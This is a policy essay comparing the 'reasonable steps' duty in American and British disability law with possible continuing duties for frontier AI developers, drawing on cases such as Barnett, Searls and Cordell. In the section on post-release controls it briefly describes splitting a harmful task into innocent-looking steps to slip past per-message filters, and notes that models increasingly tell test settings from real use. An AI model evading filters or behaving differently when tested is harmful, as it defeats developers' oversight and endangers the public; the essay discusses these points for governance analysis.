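# Reasonable Steps in Disability Law and the Duties of AI Developers

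## What is a duty to take reasonable steps, and why consider one for AI developers?

A duty to take reasonable steps is a legal duty to do what is reasonable in the circumstances to prevent or reduce a harm or disadvantage. A court or regulator judges the steps case by case instead of checking them against a list written beforehand. Disability law has one of the most developed versions of this duty. When something about a workplace or service puts a disabled person at a disadvantage, the employer or service provider has to take reasonable steps to address it. They have to look again when circumstances change, and may stop only where the cost or difficulty becomes too great. Companies that build the most capable AI models are in a partly similar position. After they release a model, people find new uses for it and new ways to abuse it, and somebody has to decide how much more the company should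 do.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers sort legal commands into rules and standards. A rule fixes in advance what people must do, as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour does. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves somebody to judge afterwards what it required. The two usually require much the same of drivers, but a speed limit can allow careless driving and forbid driving that poses little danger. A driver who does 45 past a school in thick fog obeys the limit but is almost certainly careless, while one who does 60 on an empty road at four in the morning breaks it but endangers hardly anyone. A court applying the standard can take these circumstances into account, but drivers have to guess what it will later call reasonable.

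The choice between a rule and a standard depends partly on cost, as the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). To make a rule, a legislature has to investigate the problem and settle on an answer before anyone acts, which is expensive. A standard costs little to write because most of that work comes later. But then everyone who acts under it has to work out what it requires of them, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and a court has to work it out again when a dispute arises. So a rule is worth the expense when the same situation recurs often.

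A stripped-down version of the argument fits in one line. Let W be the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard, and let a be the amount the rule saves each time somebody applies the law. Over n applications, the rule is the cheaper choice if

n × a > W, or equivalently n > W / a.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a rule costs an extra £1 million to draft and saves £500 each time it is applied. It breaks even after 2,000 applications. A road traffic rule would reach that number almost at once, but a rule for a question that comes up a dozen times a decade, in a slightly different form each time, would never recover the extra drafting cost.

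Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires, so a standard that courts would apply perfectly may still do less good than a rougher rule that everyone understands. Kaplow distinguished the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complicated laws, since a rule can be crude or very detailed. The best-known legal line for AI, the compute threshold, is a crude rule based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer used in training, so its faults may not be faults of rules in general.

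For AI safety, this calculation would involve few companies. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would come under the obligations it deals with. The situations also change from one generation of models to the next. This counts against rules more heavily than the inequality suggests, because the inequality assumes that a rule, once written, stays right. If the technology makes a rule obsolete after m applications and the legislature has to start again, the rule's savings must cover its cost within those m applications, however large n is overall.

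And the legislature or agency may not start again. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes "ossification", in which the procedures for amending regulations become so burdensome that agencies leave outdated ones standing. Dickinson would not welcome a new duty for AI developers, though, because the article defends leaving new technology to the common law, the general law that judges build up through decided cases. The article therefore supports standards over technology-specific rules, but it doesn't support a new statute.

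The small number of companies also creates a difficulty for standards. *Rules versus Standards*, a later article with nearly the same title as Kaplow's, drops the assumption that everybody knows what compliance costs. If a regulator has to learn those costs from firms, a large firm has a reason to do less than it should now to get more lenient treatment later. For example, an AI developer that shows monitoring to be inexpensive gives the regulator a reason to require more of it. Each firm in an industry of ten might gain by holding back in this way, though a single firm among thousands could not gain much. The cost argument seems to favour a standard for AI safety at present, but only if somebody besides the developers can find out what safeguards cost.

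### The disability duty in outline

The duty arises when a practice, physical feature or missing aid puts a disabled person at a disadvantage. The employer or service provider must then take a reasonable step to remove or reduce that disadvantage. The duty ends where the step would be too difficult or expensive, a limit that American and Canadian lawyers call undue hardship.

If an employee starts using a wheelchair and their desk is up a flight of stairs, the employer will almost certainly have to move the desk to the ground floor, which costs next to nothing. Installing a lift in a small rented building may be too much to ask. American and Canadian lawyers call a change the employer has to make a reasonable accommodation, and British lawyers call it a reasonable adjustment.

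In the United States, the employment part of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 is in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code. Under this law, an employer discriminates if it fails to accommodate the known limitations of a qualified worker or applicant, unless it can demonstrate undue hardship. The Code defines undue hardship as an action "requiring significant difficulty or expense".

Britain's *Equality Act 2010* requires "such steps as it is reasonable to have to take" to avoid a substantial disadvantage. The section that sets out the duty has no separate hardship clause, so the word "reasonable" defines both what the duty requires and its limit. For service providers, Schedule 2 to the Act extends the duty to "disabled persons generally". A shop or a bank must therefore consider the needs of disabled customers before any of them arrive. Lawyers call this an anticipatory duty.

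Canada's federal statute, the *Canadian Human Rights Act* (Department of Justice Canada, 1985), requires employers and service providers to accommodate people's needs up to undue hardship, "considering health, safety and cost". The provinces have their own codes. Under the Ontario Human Rights Commission's guidance, *Undue hardship*, organisations should expect some hardship and cannot count mere inconvenience when assessing whether it is undue.

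All of these provisions are standards, and none sets a sum of money above which an employer may refuse. But the Canadian federal act lets the government make regulations, after public consultation, on how to assess undue hardship. A legislature can start with a standard and turn parts of it into rules once it knows more, which could be useful for a technology as unsettled as AI.

### What a developer can still change after release

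*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and that can support many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these. The report's examples from March 2025 included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, both since overtaken by newer models. The models that count as frontier change as the field advances, which is one reason statutes usually define the term by a compute threshold.

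To deploy a model, a developer can either keep it on its own computers and sell access, or publish its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download and run. This choice largely determines what the developer can do afterwards.

With a service, every request goes from a user's account to the developer's machines and back, and the developer can intervene at several points. It can filter the incoming request, for instance with a second model that looks for questions about making nerve agents, and it can filter the answer before the user sees it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, rate such filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but note that they need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them.

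One such attack splits a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. A filter that examines one message at a time is likely to miss it, so developers have a reason to monitor how people use the model over many messages. Monitoring lets the developer close the accounts of malicious users. But Bengio and colleagues point out that enforcement can get in the way of useful safety research, and that some misuse is hard to detect.

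Developers can also use account controls in advance, by opening a model to some users before others. The law firm BCLP, in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists staged access among the European code's examples of safety measures. Tool permissions matter more as models act on their users' behalf. A model that can browse the web, run code and send email does more damage when something goes wrong than one that can only write text. The developer of a service can withdraw permissions it has granted.

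Retraining changes the model itself. Developers can train a model on known attacks so that it learns to refuse, or try to make it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, though current unlearning methods can fail under pressure and can damage other abilities. Finally, the developer can withdraw the model. The European Commission may also force a withdrawal, since its enforcement powers from August 2026 include model recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The general term for all these measures is mitigation.

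A developer loses most of its ways to control a model once people can download the weights. Users run their own copies, so the developer cannot filter their requests, monitor their use or close their accounts. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. Anyone with a copy can also train it further, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove and the spread of risk as irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, also treats access as permanent after release, and concludes that developers should hold back any model they cannot release safely.

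A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can produce open-weight models that lack harmful capabilities and resist attempts to train those capabilities back in, though curation errors and scaling the method up remain problems. Developers have to take this step before release, so for downloadable models, a duty that began only on release day would come too late to achieve much. The anticipatory version of the disability duty looks like a more promising template.

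### Why make the comparison

A developer does not know everything that matters about a model on release day, so a one-off inspection may not be enough. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before deployment. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such decisions rest on a guess, and later evidence may show that the company did too little or more than it needed to.

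The model changes as well. The European Commission's code lists several grounds for reassessing a model's risks, including further training, access to new tools, more computing power for each answer, and serious incidents involving the same model or a similar one. Attackers also learn. The success rate of attempts to get round safeguards had been falling by early 2026, but Bengio and colleagues still called it relatively high. The cost of safeguards changes too. A filter that would have doubled the cost of each answer at release may cost very little two years later, when a much smaller model can do the same job. It may then no longer be reasonable to refuse to use the filter, even if refusing was reasonable at release.

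A list of compulsory safeguards would be poorly suited to this. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. A duty to take reasonable steps partly avoids this dilemma because it can bind developers before anyone knows which safeguards will prove best. But someone must then judge whether a developer's safeguards were reasonable, and may know very little about them, since developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

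The comparison is about the form of the duty, not its purpose. Disability law exists to secure equal participation. In the analogy, the AI model corresponds to the staircase, and the people it endangers correspond to the employee who cannot climb it, so the analogy does not treat disabled people as a source of danger.

The comparison with disability law is imperfect, however. The employee usually knows about the stairs and can ask for a change, whereas a person at risk from a misused model may never have heard of it. AI developers also face attackers who adapt to defeat their filters, a problem that an employer installing a ramp does not have. Finally, the hardship limit usually weighs an employer's costs against one worker's access to a job. When the possible harm is thousands of deaths, it is unclear what expense, if any, should count as too much.

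No published proposal appears to apply the disability duty in full to AI developers, so such a duty has to be constructed and tested. The question is whether a duty to take reasonable steps, with continuing review and a hardship limit, could govern what developers of frontier models must do about risks after release, and do so better than existing AI statutes, negligence law or fixed technical thresholds. The answer depends largely on whether courts have made "reasonable" specific enough for people to follow.

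## How do courts decide whether a step is reasonable?

American and British courts have been deciding what counts as a reasonable step for a disabled worker for about thirty years. Parts of the test are now fairly predictable. For example, most employment lawyers could say how a judge would treat a request to drop a central duty of the job. It is much less clear how much cost a given benefit justifies. The two countries also divide the test into different questions and don't always put the burden of proof on the same side, which can change who wins.

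### The American test

Section 12112(b)(5) of Title 42 requires "reasonable accommodations" but excuses an employer that "can demonstrate" undue hardship. These two parts are hard to fit together. The hardship defence is redundant if "reasonable" means "not too expensive", but if it means only "effective", an employer must prove hardship to refuse even a silly request.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered this question in *US Airways, Inc. v. Barnett* (2002). Robert Barnett hurt his back while working as a cargo handler and used his seniority to move to a lighter job in the mailroom. In 1992 he learned that at least two employees senior to him planned to bid for that job, so he asked the airline to make an exception to its seniority system. The airline let him stay in the mailroom for five months while it considered his request, then refused, and he lost his job.

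Barnett argued that an accommodation was reasonable if it met his needs. The airline argued that no accommodation that broke seniority rules could be reasonable. The Court rejected both positions and approved a two-stage test that many lower courts were already using. First, the worker has to show that the accommodation seems reasonable on its face, meaning "ordinarily or in the run of cases". This stage is mainly about employers in general. The employer then has to show that the accommodation would cause undue hardship in its particular circumstances.

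The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the employment part of the ADA, revised its guidance after the ruling. Under the EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Reasonable Accommodation and Undue Hardship under the ADA* (2002), an accommodation is reasonable if it appears "feasible" or "plausible", and it must also be effective. For example, an employee with a hearing disability who has to telephone the public might ask for a text telephone. The device is common and would let the employee do the job, so the request meets both requirements.

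Barnett's request was harder to justify because the Supreme Court held that a conflict with seniority rules ordinarily makes an accommodation unreasonable. Employees rely on those rules for fair and uniform treatment. But a worker can still prove special circumstances, for example by showing that the employer changes the system so often that nobody expects it to hold, or that the system already has so many exceptions that one more would hardly matter. In a concurring opinion, available online from the O'Connor Institute, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted the airline's concession that its seniority policy gave employees no enforceable rights. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether this was enough to show special circumstances.

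This turned part of the standard into something close to a rule. Seniority systems are common, so settling how to treat them avoids a lot of argument, as we would expect from Kaplow's point about frequency. Courts still decide unusual cases under the open-ended test.

### Weighing cost against benefit

Richard Posner and Guido Calabresi, two appeal judges who had also been prominent scholars of law and economics, had already considered the role of cost in the first stage.

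Posner's case was *Vande Zande v. Wisconsin Department of Administration* (1995), which Stein (2003) recounts in *The Law and Economics of Disability Accommodations*. Lori Vande Zande used a wheelchair and worked for the state's housing division. The department had already put in a ramp, altered a bathroom and bought furniture to suit her. But she could not use the counter in the office kitchenette, which was 36 inches high. Rebuilding the kitchenette would have cost up to $2,000, so the department installed a lower counter across the hall. The other dispute was about working from home, which she needed to do for weeks at a time because of pressure ulcers. During one eight-week period, the department paid her full-time wages for all but sixteen and a half hours, which she had to take as sick leave.

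Vande Zande argued that "reasonable" meant suited to her disability, whatever the cost. Posner replied that Wisconsin might then have to spend unlimited sums, and even raise taxes, for a trivial improvement. He held that a step's cost must not be out of proportion to its benefit, though a step can still be reasonable if it costs slightly more than it is worth. Vande Zande lost her claim about the kitchenette because it made too little difference to her work, and her claim about working from home because the department had already done more than the law required.

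Stein reports that Calabresi, writing for the Second Circuit in *Borkowski v. Valley Central School District* (1995), would call an accommodation reasonable only if its costs were "not clearly disproportionate" to its benefits. Kathleen Borkowski taught library skills, and a road accident had damaged her memory, concentration and balance. The school district refused her tenure after a three-year probation. One assessor had reported that she had trouble controlling her class and sat down during the lesson. The trial judge ruled for the district without a trial, but the appeal court revived the case because nobody had established whether a teacher's aide would have let her do the essential parts of the job. The district had also produced no evidence of hardship. The case arose under the Rehabilitation Act, an older statute whose provisions the ADA adopted.

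The two stages can be written as a pair of inequalities. Let C be the cost of the step, B its benefit to the worker (in money, which is already a stretch) and R the employer's resources. The employer has to take the step if

C ≤ k × B (the first stage) and C ≤ h × R (the second).

Here k is a number somewhat above 1, and h is the share of its resources that an employer can fairly be required to spend. This simplifies the law, because Calabresi also counted benefits to other people when judging hardship. Neither judge gave k or h a value.

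The inequalities help explain why Vande Zande lost. The State of Wisconsin could easily afford $2,000, so her kitchenette would have passed the second test, but it failed the first because Posner thought B was tiny.

Some critics think courts should not apply the first test at all. The legal scholar Mark Weber, according to a review in Jotwell, treats reasonable accommodation and undue hardship as "two sides of the same coin". On this view, courts should compare the cost with the employer's resources and leave out the benefit. The National Council on Disability's *Reasonable Accommodation After Barnett* similarly objects that the Supreme Court introduced a separate reasonableness standard instead of analysing the hardship factors in the statute. The EEOC describes undue hardship as the "only statutory limitation" on the duty.

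Weber's reading fits the structure of the statute quite well, but it gives the word "reasonable" very little meaning, and it would make a rich employer pay for changes that hardly help anyone. The problem would be worse for AI developers, because a company with billions in revenue could afford almost any single safeguard. A test that ignored benefits would therefore require it to adopt nearly all of them, including the useless ones. Posner's version looks better suited to AI developers, provided somebody can estimate the benefit, which is harder for a safeguard against a rare catastrophe than for a lowered kitchen sink.

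### Who has to prove what in America

The federal appeal courts do not fully agree about the burden of proof. In New York and its neighbouring states, the worker has to prove little. The Second Circuit (1999) quoted *Borkowski*'s rule that the worker need only identify an accommodation whose costs do not, on their face, clearly exceed its benefits, and it was still applying *Borkowski* in *Laguerre v. National Grid USA* (2022). Once the worker has produced some evidence that a reasonable accommodation exists, the employer loses if the court remains unpersuaded either way. The worker must still show that the accommodation would make it possible to do the job, which for a transfer includes showing that a post is vacant.

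The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, requires more of the worker, who must show that the accommodation is "objectively reasonable". The employer must then produce evidence of hardship, which the worker can rebut, but the burden of persuading the court stays with the worker. In a close case, a worker could therefore win in New York but lose in Kentucky on the same evidence.

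### Essential functions

An employer does not have to remove an essential function, which the EEOC defines as a fundamental duty of the job. It also does not have to lower production standards that it applies to everyone, though it may have to help a disabled worker meet them.

The Sixth Circuit applied this limit in *Tawna Bowles v. SSRG II, LLC* (2025). Bowles has arthritis in her knees. The restaurant chain Chicken Salad Chick hired her for a job that its staff informally called "cashier". She asked to sit for five minutes after every ten minutes of standing, and the company refused. The job also involved carrying food to tables, restocking drinks and cleaning, and any of these tasks could come up without warning. The court concluded that moving around and switching between tasks were essential functions. Bowles would have been unavailable for them for a third of her shift, and her colleagues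 would have had to fill in. The court held that her request was unreasonable on its face, so the company did not have to prove hardship.

The EEOC's guidance gives an example with the opposite outcome. A cashier with lupus tires easily and asks for a stool, which the agency considers a common-sense solution because she can do the job just as well sitting down. The Sixth Circuit had accepted similar arguments in two earlier cases, one about a shop worker who wanted a stool at the till and the other about a mobile-phone salesman. It distinguished those cases because moving around was not essential to either job.

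Bowles's onboarding papers mentioned a need to "sit down when needed", but the court thought a request like this was too vague to count. Her more specific request failed because it was too rigid. A request to sit at the till whenever no other task needed doing might have done better, but the court found that she had not made one and that it would not have met her needs anyway.

The decision is reasonable on the evidence the court had, but most of that evidence came from the company. By statute, an employer's written job description is evidence of the job's essential functions, and the judges also relied on testimony from managers and on how few breaks the company had allowed. This gives employers some power to avoid the duty through how they define the job.

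Macfarlane (2026), in *The Higher Education Accommodation Mistake*, argues that courts defer to universities about which parts of their programmes are "fundamental", and that calling a part fundamental works "like a silver bullet" against disabled students. This deference has limits, though. The Second Circuit faulted the University at Buffalo's medical school for refusing a student's request without offering a "plainly reasonable" alternative or trying to show that the request was unreasonable. An AI developer under a similar duty would have a strong incentive to describe open-ended usefulness as essential to its product, so a court would have to examine that description for itself.

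An employer may owe an accommodation even to a worker who can perform the job's essential functions without one, according to the law firm Proskauer's note *Second Circuit Clarifies ADA Standard on Reasonable Accommodations* (2025). The note discusses a March 2025 decision in which the Second Circuit revived the claim of a teacher with post-traumatic stress disorder.

### The British test

Britain's Equality Act has no hardship clause, so its test has only one stage. Section 20(3) requires an employer to take reasonable steps when its "provision, criterion or practice" puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage compared with people who are not disabled. The employer has this duty only if it knows, or ought to know, about the disability and the likely disadvantage.

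The Equality and Human Rights Commission's statutory Code of Practice on Employment (2011) lists factors that a tribunal might take into account. They include how effective and practicable the step would be, what it would cost, how much disruption it would cause, the employer's size and resources, and any outside help with the cost. The code does not weight these factors.

The test is objective, so the tribunal decides for itself what was reasonable. Lawyers often cite *Smith v Churchills Stairlifts* (2005) for this. The company had offered Smith a job as a travelling salesman, then withdrew the offer because it feared that he could not carry the sample, a full-size radiator cabinet. The Court of Appeal upheld his claim, ruling that the company should have let him try selling without the cabinet for a while. The original tribunal had also found, on a separate claim, that the company was justified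 in withdrawing the offer. The Court of Appeal saw no contradiction between an employer having a defensible reason for its decision and failing to take a reasonable step.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Rentokil Initial UK Ltd v M Miller* (2024) concerned a pest control technician who developed multiple sclerosis and could no longer work at height, which made up about 40% of his job. Miller applied for an office role supporting the technicians but did badly in the written tests, scoring 16 out of 30 for verbal usage and 7 out of 30 for maths. Rentokil turned him down and dismissed him. The employment tribunal decided that Rentokil should have given him a four-week trial in the office role. He knew the work that the role supported, he already wrote reports and kept records, and the company could have taught him Excel.

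The Appeal Tribunal held that a trial period can be an adjustment, rejecting Rentokil's argument that it is only a way of finding things out, like a medical report. A trial changes what the worker does, whereas consulting the worker or commissioning a report changes nothing about the job and so is not a step by itself. A trial also does not have to be certain to succeed, and the original tribunal had put Miller's chances at 50%. By the same reasoning, switching on a promising but unproven filter would count as a step for an AI developer, but testing its model for dangerous abilities and doing nothing else would not.

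The case also clarified the burden of proof. The worker has to prove that the employer's practice caused a substantial disadvantage, and has to identify, at least in broad outline, an adjustment that looks potentially reasonable. The burden may then pass to the employer to show that it was not reasonable to expect that adjustment. According to an earlier decision, the burden is split this way because the employer is best placed to say what is feasible in its own business, but could not possibly prove that no reasonable adjustment of any kind existed.

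Rentokil struggled to meet this burden. The manager who had rejected Miller did not give evidence, and no one could show that the company had considered him differently from any other applicant. The Appeal Tribunal noted that an employer that investigates with the duty in mind may later have better evidence that it acted reasonably. Tribunals must weigh that evidence carefully and judge the employer on the information available when it made the decision, but they do not have to defer to the employer's view.

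Employers can still win under this test, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *Golam Chowdhury v Network Rail Infrastructure Limited* (2025) shows. Chowdhury worked at London Bridge station and had a painful foot condition that made it hard to stand or walk for long. He argued that Network Rail should have moved him to a job in human resources, but he had no experience of that work and the tribunal accepted that experience was essential. He met the criteria for a receptionist job but could not work full time. That part of his claim also failed, because nobody had suggested to the tribunal that he could do the job part time.

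### The same question, divided differently

Suppose an employee who is losing their sight asks a struggling family firm for screen-reading software that costs £1,500 a year. In America the request passes the first stage easily, because many employers provide such software. The firm's finances matter at the second stage, where the firm has to produce evidence of hardship. In Britain the tribunal considers the finances as one factor in a single judgement about reasonableness, but by then the burden of proof will usually have passed to the firm, so the result is probably the same.

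If an employer refuses to make an exception to its seniority rules for a disabled worker, an American judge will ordinarily dismiss the worker's claim before trial unless the worker can show special circumstances. A British tribunal does not presume that the request is unreasonable, and would look at how much the exception would affect colleagues. The House of Lords held in *Archibald v Fife Council* (2004) that the duty to make reasonable adjustments can require an employer to treat a disabled worker more favourably than others.

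On seniority, American law works more like a rule and British law more like a standard. As the Appeal Tribunal explained in Chowdhury's case, reasonableness is a question of fact for the tribunal that hears the evidence. Two tribunals could reach different views on similar jobs without either making a legal error.

### Do the courts explain themselves?

The ADA lists factors to consider, such as an employer's size and finances, but does not say how to balance them. Stein argues that American judges then tend to rule that an accommodation was or was not reasonable without explaining how they decided. The trial judge in Barnett's case, for instance, relied on the seniority system's having been in place for decades, and did not discuss how many employees an exception would affect or what it would cost the airline. Even Posner and Calabresi, who both called for cost-benefit analysis, did not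 carry one out with numbers.

Stein blames this partly on how early the cases end. Employers won more than 92% of cases under the employment part of the ADA between 1992 and 1997, according to an American Bar Association report that Stein cites, and many ended before a jury heard them. Stein adds that appeal courts review such rulings only for abuse of discretion, and so never weigh reasonableness themselves. But in *Bowles*, the Sixth Circuit reviewed the ruling from scratch. If anything, that makes the criticism stronger, because appeal judges have had the chance to explain the balance and mostly have not done so.

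Covo (2025) argues in *The Contractualization of Disability Rights Law* that courts fill gaps in disability statutes with ideas from commercial contract law. Those ideas suit businesses of similar bargaining power much better than they suit a worker negotiating with an employer.

The 92% figure is weak evidence of how courts judge reasonableness, because many workers in those years lost on whether they counted as disabled at all, and Congress has since widened the definition. Easy requests also tend not to reach court, because employers grant them. Stein concedes that American courts routinely end cases before trial to reduce their caseloads, and not just in disability claims.

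Courts can give useful guidance without stating any weights. A restaurant manager who read *Bowles* would learn that providing a stool at a fixed till is probably reasonable, and that allowing timed sitting breaks in a job with constant movement probably isn't. The "clearly disproportionate" test also requires only rough estimates in most cases. If a $100 chair lets someone keep their job, a court can apply the test without knowing the exact value of k. British tribunals often give fuller findings, but they don't put numbers on the factors either. In Chowdhury's case, the Appeal Tribunal confirmed that tribunals need not set out every step of their reasoning.

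These replies work for cheap steps and for situations that recur. They help much less when a step is expensive and its benefit is uncertain, because the answer then depends on how much cost a given benefit justifies, which courts have left open. Disputes about AI safeguards would probably involve such steps more often than disputes about chairs.

Between them, the American and British cases supply seven elements that a reasonable steps duty could borrow:

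1. Something that the duty holder controls causes a substantial disadvantage, and the duty holder knows this or ought to.
2. A specific change would or might reduce the disadvantage. Investigation alone does not count.
3. The cost of the change is not clearly out of proportion to its benefit, on the information available at the time.
4. The change leaves the essential functions of the job in place.
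5. The change would not cause undue hardship to this particular duty holder.
6. The claimant identifies an apparently reasonable step, and the duty holder then has to justify refusing it.
7. A court or tribunal decides objectively, without having to defer to the duty holder.

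## When does cost excuse a refusal?

Most accommodations cost little or nothing. The Job Accommodation Network, an advice service funded by the U.S. Department of Labor, surveys the employers that consult it. In results from 2023, about 49% of the employers that gave cost information said the accommodation had cost nothing. About 43% reported a one-off cost, with a median of $300, and only about 7% had a continuing annual cost. Because these employers sought advice, they may be unusually willing to help or have unusually difficult cases. Employers that refused a request as too expensive also have no cost to report, so the survey probably misses the most expensive requests, where courts have to decide whether the cost is excessive.

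### Whose money counts

The U.S. Code's *§ 12111. Definitions* lists four groups of factors for deciding whether an accommodation would cause undue hardship:

1. the nature and cost of the accommodation;
2. the finances and staff numbers of the facility involved, and the effect on its expenses and operation;
3. the finances and size of the whole employer, and the number, type and location of its facilities;
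4. the type of business, including how its workforce is organised and how separate the facility is from the rest of the employer.

A court can also consider other factors. The third group covers the whole employer, so a branch of a rich company can't refuse on grounds of cost just because its own budget is small.

The fourth group matters when a business is only loosely connected to a larger one. In guidance published with its *Regulations to Implement the Equal Employment Provisions of the ADA*, the EEOC says courts must first settle whose resources to consider. If a fast-food franchise has no financial tie to the parent brand beyond an annual fee, only the franchise's own resources count. The same question would arise for AI developers, since some belong to much larger technology groups and others depend on investors who could withdraw.

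The regulations require courts to consider the net cost of an accommodation, taking account of tax credits, tax deductions and outside funding. Hardship also covers more than money. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *ADA—Defenses—Undue Hardship*, includes accommodations that would be unduly "disruptive" or would fundamentally alter the business. The EEOC's guidance gives the example of a nightclub that would lose its atmosphere if it turned up the lights for a waiter with poor sight. The club may refuse to do that, but it must provide another accommodation if one would work without causing undue hardship.

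### A nurse's interpreter

Lauren Searls, who is deaf, trained as a nurse at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. The school provided a sign language interpreter during her placements on a ward called Halsted 8, and in 2012 the ward's manager offered her a job there at about $59,500 a year. Searls asked for a full-time interpreter. The hospital's accessibility consultant first priced this at $240,000 a year for two interpreters, then at $120,000 after Searls explained that she needed only one. The hospital withdrew the offer because of the cost.

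In *Searls v. Johns Hopkins Hospital* (2016), a federal district judge in Maryland rejected the hospital's hardship defence without a trial. The hospital had argued only about the budgets of the ward ($3.4 million) and its department ($88 million). The interpreter would have cost $120,000, which was about 3.5% of the ward's budget and 0.14% of the department's, but only 0.007% of the hospital's overall operating budget of $1.7 billion.

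Even the $120,000 figure was doubtful. The consultant found that a full-time medical interpreter earned between $40,000 and $60,000, and at a hearing in December 2015 the hospital could not explain why one interpreter would cost at least twice as much. The judge treated $120,000 as the most the interpreter could cost, and the defence still failed.

A nursing director at the hospital wrote that the department's "threshold is zero for interpreter costs" and that it would have to lay off four nurses to pay for two interpreters. The judge replied that the layoffs would be necessary only if the hospital had budgeted nothing for accommodations. She relied on an earlier appeals court ruling that an employer's accommodation budget is irrelevant to hardship, because otherwise an employer could budget nothing and never be liable. An AI developer under a similar duty could not justify refusing a safeguard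 by saying that its safety team had already spent its budget.

The judge also gave weight to Searls's later employment. A hospital in Rochester, New York, hired her in January 2013 and provided a full-time interpreter, and she earned promotions there. Because a similar employer was paying for an interpreter, it is hard to call the expense unbearable.

A single trial judge made this decision. The parties told the court in April 2016 that they had settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Accommodations Usually Cheap, but Cost Limits Untested*, so the ruling was not appealed.

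### A diplomat's lipspeakers

Jane Cordell, a profoundly deaf British diplomat, worked with lipspeakers, who silently repeat what people say so that a deaf person can lip-read it. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office paid for them in Warsaw, where she did well as a First Secretary. In 2009 the incoming ambassador to Kazakhstan invited her to be his deputy in Astana. The Foreign Office estimated the cost of the support she would need, decided it was too expensive and withdrew the posting.

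Officials first estimated that lipspeakers would cost about £309,000 a year, with a team of up to six flying out for two weeks at a time. Cordell thought that four-week shifts would halve the number of flights and reduce the cost to about £202,000. The employment tribunal found that the cost would be at least £249,500, and probably more. The headnote to the appeal judgment gives about £230,000, but the tribunal's finding is the better figure.

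The tribunal found that spending this much would not have been reasonable, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the decision in *Cordell v Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (2011). Cordell's best argument was that the Foreign Office paid boarding-school fees for diplomats' children, up to about £25,000 per child per year. One former High Commissioner had seven children, so a single family could in theory receive £175,000 a year. The appeal judges accepted that this was relevant, but held that what an employer spends on other things can only suggest what it should spend on an adjustment.

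The judges wrote that "there is no objective measure" for balancing the disadvantage to an employee against the cost of removing it. A tribunal has to decide what is right and just, though it should not "simply stick a finger in the air". It can consider the size of any budget for adjustments, what the employer spends in comparable situations, what other employers spend, and any level of spending agreed with unions.

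These comparisons would be useful for AI safeguards too. If four developers pay for round-the-clock monitoring of dangerous requests, a fifth will struggle to show that it can't afford to. But the industry is so small that if a few firms all spent little, low spending could look normal.

### Why Searls won and Cordell lost

The Foreign Office's budget for adjustments was £562,934 in 2009/10, according to *The cost of reasonable adjustments*, a note by the law firm Weightmans.

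| | Searls | Cordell |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | at most $120,000 | at least £249,500 |
| Compared with salary | about 2 times | about 5 times |
| Compared with local spending | 3.5% of the ward's budget | more than the cost of all local staff at the embassy |
| Share of accommodation budget | nothing budgeted | about 44% |
| Share of whole budget | 0.007% | no figure in the judgment |
| Cost of similar support elsewhere | no figure, but another hospital paid | about £146,000 in Warsaw |

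Cordell's support was much more expensive, at £249,500 a year (roughly $400,000 at the exchange rates of the time), but this doesn't explain the result by itself. The sum was far less than 0.1% of the Foreign Office's annual budget. The Maryland judge would probably have rejected the cost defence in Cordell's case.

The courts differed mainly in what they compared the cost with. The British tribunal acknowledged the Foreign Office's large overall budget, but gave more attention to smaller sums such as Cordell's salary and the adjustments budget. The Appeal Tribunal allowed these comparisons as context, while agreeing that an employer can't limit its duty by choosing a small budget. American law gives such comparisons much less weight. Under the EEOC's guidance, comparing the cost with the worker's salary is not enough to excuse a refusal, and the Maryland judge gave the accommodation budget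 no weight.

The facts also differed. Nobody knew whether enough lipspeakers would agree to work in Astana, but Searls had already worked on the same ward with an interpreter. Searls lost the whole job, while Cordell kept hers. The Foreign Office's head of human resources thought Cordell could apply for equally challenging roles, although Cordell feared she would never become an ambassador.

Finally, the Appeal Tribunal could overturn the decision only for an error of law, so it did not have to agree that £249,500 was too much.

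*Searls* also leaves open how to treat expenses that add up. Almost any single expense looks tiny next to a $1.7 billion budget, but a thousand expenses of $120,000 would take 7% of it. The judge did not need to consider this because the hospital had only one request. An AI developer might face dozens of proposed safeguards at once, each affordable alone, so a duty for developers would need some way of counting the total cost.

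### What an employer has to prove

American courts expect employers to show evidence of hardship, and several have lost because they had none. Victor Robinson, a deaf truck driver, had a federal exemption from the hearing standard for commercial drivers. He trained with an interpreter in the back seat at a school owned by Werner Enterprises, a large trucking company. Werner then refused to hire him. It required new drivers to spend four to six weeks on the road with a trainer, and said that only spoken instructions were safe. A vice president told Robinson, "we can't hire you because of your deafness".

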